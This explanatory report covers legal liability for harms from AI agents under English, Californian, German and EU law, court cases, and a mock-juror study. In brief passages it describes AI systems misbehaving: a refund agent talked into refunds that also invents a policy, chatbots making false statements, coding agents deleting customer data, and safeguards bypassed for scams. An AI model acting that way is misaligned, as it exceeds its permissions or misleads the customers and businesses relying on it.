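| Responsibility for those acting on one's behalf | The employer, or the company that delegated the work | A wrong by the employee or other representative | Usually little, since careful supervision is no excuse | Usually little |

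### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a person has to show that a company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and harmed them as a result. Test records can help either side. A builder that ran 3,000 trials with delayed payments can use the records to show that it was careful, but if the trials revealed double refunds and it released the agent anyway, they help the claimant. Skipping the trials is no safer for the builder, because a court can ask what a reasonable builder would have tested, and common practice in the industry strongly influences the answer.

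*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* explains how these rules apply to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The UKJT published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind the courts, but English judges have decided few cases on AI, and lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to be influential.

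The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) thinks a developer, a deployer or both would very probably be liable for harm that an AI system causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This makes testing before release more important, because a developer whose tests show its model giving in to persuasion can hardly call that behaviour unforeseeable. A developer that did not test for this may still have to explain why.

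Warnings matter most when the person harmed ignored them, because a court can then reduce the compensation, though not to zero. Pinsent Masons quotes the UKJT's examples of a user who disregards an AI system's warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. A retailer that noticed the first double refunds on Monday but left the agent running until Friday might recover less from the builder.

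The statement is more favourable to companies whose products other people misuse. They are unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances have to be for them to be liable. This benefits model developers most. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which discusses the earlier draft, adds that developers are unlikely to owe a duty if someone uses a model for an unforeseeable purpose and a company further down the supply chain has not tested it enough.

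Agent builders are in a harder position. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls companies that develop AI applications the "squeezed middle". A builder may have to compensate a victim when its contract with the model developer covers little of the cost. If the model developer was also at fault towards the victim, the builder may be able to claim a contribution from it outside the contract. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) illustrates such a claim with an example involving an NHS hospital trust and an AI developer.

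English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares English and EU law using the example of a retailer with this kind of loss. Such a retailer usually has a stronger claim under its contract with its supplier.

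California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

AB 316 bars everyone in the chain from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it creates no new right to compensation and does not settle which of them pays. A builder can still argue that the double refund was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that the retailer was partly at fault.

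### False statements by a company's AI

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could book at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

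Air Canada had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another, so publishing the correct policy elsewhere on the site was no defence.

This closely resembles the refund agent's invented rule, and it suggests that the customer will first make a claim against the retailer. But the decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt made no claim against the chatbot's supplier. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company with records of thorough tests might have had a better defence.

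Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it displays above search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

Under older German case law, a search engine was liable for other people's false claims only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. A German court refused to apply that rule to Google's AI Overviews because the summaries were in Google's own words and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court also considered the summaries less necessary than search results, which people need to find anything online (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). Google replied that users can "dig deeper and verify"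 (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), but the court had already dismissed that argument.

If a company is liable only after a complaint, it can wait for complaints and correct each error. Liability from the first false statement gives it more reason to look for errors before release.

The Munich ruling is an interim order from a lower court and did not award damages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was planning to appeal. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under different laws, and Germany's highest civil court may consider the question on appeal from Hamm. Google built and ran the summaries, so the case gives little guidance on how to divide liability between a builder and a deployer.

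### Responsibility for those acting on one's behalf

Employers normally have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a retailer could not escape liability by proving that it had tested its refund agent well.

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UKJT's final statement on English law rejects vicarious liability for the acts of an AI itself, which is not a legal person. The statement discusses duties that a company keeps when it gives the work to someone else, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. An employer can also be liable if an employee uses AI carelessly. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) considers it plausible that US courts could extend employers' liability to AI agents acting for their designers or users.

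In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, and this older meaning now matters to companies that build AI. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging that its tools, which employers use to decide which job applicants to interview, discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal court in California dismissed the first version of his complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday could count as an employment agency.

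In July 2024 the court let a new version of the lawsuit against Workday proceed. It accepted that employers might have made Workday their agent by delegating their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage", according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. The court distinguished Workday's tools from spreadsheets and email, to which employers delegate no such responsibility, according to the law journal article *Mobley v. Workday* (2024).

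Four more applicants over forty joined the case, saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. The court's May 2025 *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allows people with similar age claims to pursue them together. In 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people, HR Dive reported.

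On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. She dismissed some of the newer claims because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday could be directly liable under the California law for its own part in the decisions, whether or not its customers are liable.

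No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings decide only which claims can continue, and they concern discrimination law, so they do not make agent builders liable for every kind of mistake. But they show that a builder can face claims as well as its customers. The collective claim also gives builders more reason to test for bias before release, since few rejected applicants would sue a software company on their own.

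### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) calls it a complete overhaul of the 1985 rules. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. In May 2026, the EU corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which left products released on that day outside both the old and the new rules.

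The Directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The builder of an AI agent therefore counts as a manufacturer, and the model developer can count as the manufacturer of a component. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent, or builds one for its own use, can also be a manufacturer. Open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

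Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A user could therefore have a claim if a personal assistant deleted family photographs and there was no free backup. The Directive would not cover the data that coding agents deleted from a Replit customer's database or PocketOS's records.

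Purely financial losses, privacy breaches and discrimination do not count on their own either, which rules out nearly everything that could go wrong with the refund agent.

| Fault | Who loses | Claim under the Directive | More promising claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers talk the agent into refunds | Retailer | No | Contract with the builder |
| The agent invents a refund rule | Customer | No | Contract or consumer law, against the retailer |
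| The agent pays twice | Retailer | No | Return of the money by the customer; contract with the builder |
| The agent refuses more claims in poor English | Customer | No | Contract with the retailer, or discrimination law if the pattern follows ethnic origin |
| The agent reveals a private address | Recipient of the gift | Only if injury or other covered damage follows | Data protection law, against the retailer |

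The new rules therefore give the refund agent's builder little extra reason to test it. They matter much more for an agent that can damage someone's home. Suppose an agent that controls a family's heating turns off the frost protection during a cold week, and a burst pipe causes €30,000 of damage.

The family would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The manufacturer's instructions are relevant, but a warning that "the agent may make mistakes" would not make an unsafe agent safe. According to the Directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

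#### Changes after sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after release. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a company that runs an agent online will usually keep control after release. If the company switches to a new model in January and the model turns off frost protection in February, the company cannot rely on good test results from before release.

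A customer that substantially modifies an agent without the builder's consent, then sells it or puts it to work, also becomes a manufacturer. The customer is not liable if it proves that the defect is in a part it did not change. An agent can also change substantially through its own learning. A builder that lets its agent learn from each home therefore needs to test how the agent might change after release, as well as how it behaves at release.

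#### Component makers and recourse

If a faulty model caused the agent's mistake, the family can claim the full €30,000 from either the builder or the model developer. If the model was sound and the builder gave it the wrong temperature limit, the developer has a defence, because the fault lies in the design of the finished product. If a company is outside the EU, the family can claim from the importer or an authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the family can claim from a fulfilment company, such as one that both stores and dispatches the product.

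A company that pays the family can seek money from the others under national law and their contracts. Contracts between the companies can't limit what the family receives. But if the builder's contract caps the developer's liability at €10,000, the builder may have to pay €20,000 of the cost of a fault in the model. The developer then has less reason to prevent such faults, unless it expects families to sue it directly.

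The Directive similarly protects small suppliers of software components by letting a larger manufacturer agree in advance not to reclaim its payments from them. This could help a small firm that makes one tool for an agent, but it does little for a small builder that depends on a large model developer, because the builder assembles the product.

#### Evidence and defences

A family can rarely explain how an AI agent went wrong. Once it has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including test results and logs, in a form that people can understand. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. The court will presume that the agent was defective if

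- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
- the agent obviously malfunctioned in normal use

If the agent is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions, but it may have no evidence to show the court if it kept none of its test results.

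Tests also matter for one of the main defences. A company is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. If it ran 300 trials and 3,000 would have revealed the problem, the defence should fail. This standard applies for as long as the company controls the product, so it also has to keep up with new methods for finding faults. EU countries can restrict this defence for some products.

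A company pays less if the injured person was also at fault, but not merely because a third party contributed to the harm. If a landlord installed the heating agent carelessly, the builder would still owe the family just as much, although it might be able to recover some of the money from the landlord under national law.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, it would have covered damage caused by an AI system's output, or by its failure to produce one, whatever the system's risk category. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with purely financial losses therefore still depend on contracts, data protection law and 27 sets of national rules.

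### How mock jurors divide the blame

In the United States, a jury often decides how much of the blame each party bears. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans recruited online to divide the blame for unintentional harms involving generative AI. Each person judged two of four written cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. The study groups the companies behind the AI as the "deployer", but this section calls them the AI company to avoid confusion with a retailer.

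Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI company, the person using the AI and the AI system. They then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault and divided the fault again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks for both cases, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI in at least one case.

Three participants gave the same first answer about the leaked manuscript, then reassigned the AI's 15% share differently. The last column shows how much of a $100,000 loss the victim could recover if the court deducted only the victim's own share.

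| Answer | Victim | AI company | User | AI system | Victim could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| First participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Second participant's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Third participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues use "leakage" to describe blame that the AI company could have absorbed but that goes to the victim or user instead. This happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). But the second participant only increased everyone's share proportionally, which seems reasonable. Measured against a proportional increase, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame towards victims and users.

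Even that figure may include people who changed their minds. The study had no comparison group that could blame the AI both times they answered, so it cannot separate changes of mind from the effect of removing that option. If the leakage is real, it weakens the incentive to take care. The AI company would be responsible for $30,000 of the loss under the third participant's answer, compared with $55,000 under the first participant's.

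In the last stage, some participants learned about a rule under which a small change in blame has a large financial effect. Under contributory negligence, for example, a victim who is even slightly at fault receives nothing. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault. Two other rules had thresholds at 50% and 51%. A calculator showed participants how much each party would pay.

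Only 10 of 258 answers under these rules changed enough to cross a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a comparison group that learned only about rules without thresholds. Across the four rules combined, the share of answers on the side that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a clear effect, but the sample was too small to exclude a moderate effect. For the 51% rule, the interval ran from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 14.9.

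Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability should apply to companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. A victim could then collect from the AI company if the user has no money. This rule would not help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that the rule could slow innovation at smaller companies.

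The data-loss case most resembles an AI agent's mistake. The victim had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels, and participants gave him 41% of the blame on average. This is consistent with warnings helping defendants, but no participants judged a version without the emails, so the emails' effect is unknown.

Mock verdicts can show how people reason about blame when an AI is involved. They are a poor guide to real awards, because these participants read short descriptions alone, heard no lawyers or witnesses and did not deliberate. The study also leaves the division of liability between developer and deployer to contracts, so it has no evidence on how jurors would divide blame among the refund agent's developer, builder and retailer.

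### Strict liability for developers

Some lawyers want model developers to pay for the harm their systems cause even when they were careful. An article in Noema argues that negligence law requires too little of developers. A developer that does the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluations is unlikely to be liable if someone bypasses the safeguards and runs a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

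Strict liability can encourage precautions that courts do not yet expect. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of causing €1 million of harm. Standard tests costing €5,000 reduce this to 0.5%, and a new monitoring method costing €2,000 would reduce it further to 0.1%. Under negligence, a developer that runs the standard tests owes nothing for the remaining harm and has no financial reason to try the new method. Under strict liability, the new method saves the developer €4,000 in expected claims.

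The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the best-known case for extending strict liability to advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. *Insuring emerging risks* describes these as unusual activities with a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Weil would add training and releasing advanced AI systems whose abilities developers cannot reliably predict or control.

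Weil also proposes punitive damages in cases where a smaller accident could have become a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a €10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a €100 billion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds €10 million to the expected harm, but a bankrupt developer would pay almost none of it. Adding €1 billion to the court award for the smaller accident would raise the developer's expected costs before release by the same €10 million.

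To make this calculation, a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance of catastrophe were ten times lower than assumed, the right addition would be €100 million. Courts would also have to change the usual rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the developer would need enough money or insurance to pay.

The Future of Life Institute (2023) argues that providers should bear more of the liability when they do not pass on what they know about a system's testing and training data to the companies that operate it. This is persuasive for faults that the provider could have disclosed.

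The main reply is that a developer controls only part of a finished agent. It cannot prevent a double refund caused by one retailer's slow payment system, so making it pay would raise the model's price without making that agent safer. Strict liability is better suited to faults in the model itself, such as a tendency to break into other companies' computers. The EU's product rules make roughly this distinction, since they hold a component manufacturer liable only if its component is defective.

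Another objection is that deployers would become careless if developers paid for everything. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) separates the position of people who choose to rely on an agent from the liability of developers and deployers to outsiders. A retailer that ignored its own payment limit should bear its own loss. But the person whose address leaked had no chance to take precautions, so letting that person claim from any company at fault would not encourage them to be careless.

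Strict liability could also keep useful products off the market. A developer receives only part of the benefit its model creates, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold a model that does more good than harm. Small developers would have the most trouble getting insurance. These effects are plausible, but their size is unknown. The EU may provide better evidence, since the Commission must publish a database of important judgments under the new Directive and evaluate the Directive's costs and benefits by 9 December 2030.

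A policy brief from the think tank interface proposes a compromise in which liability depends on how autonomous an agent is. It draws on the UK's rules for self-driving vehicles. For the refund agent, the retailer would be mainly responsible while a clerk approves every payment, and the builder or developer would take on more responsibility as the agent acts more on its own. The UKJT's statement similarly treats autonomy and the degree of supervision as important to a developer's liability.

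The retailer, however, often chooses the level of autonomy, so it would have a reason to switch off human approval if doing so moved liability to the builder. The builder should take on more responsibility only for the levels of autonomy it has tested and approved, much as a vehicle's authorisation specifies where it may drive itself. The agent's permissions also matter, because an agent that can pay €50 without approval can do far less damage than one that asks a tired clerk to approve payments of €50,000.
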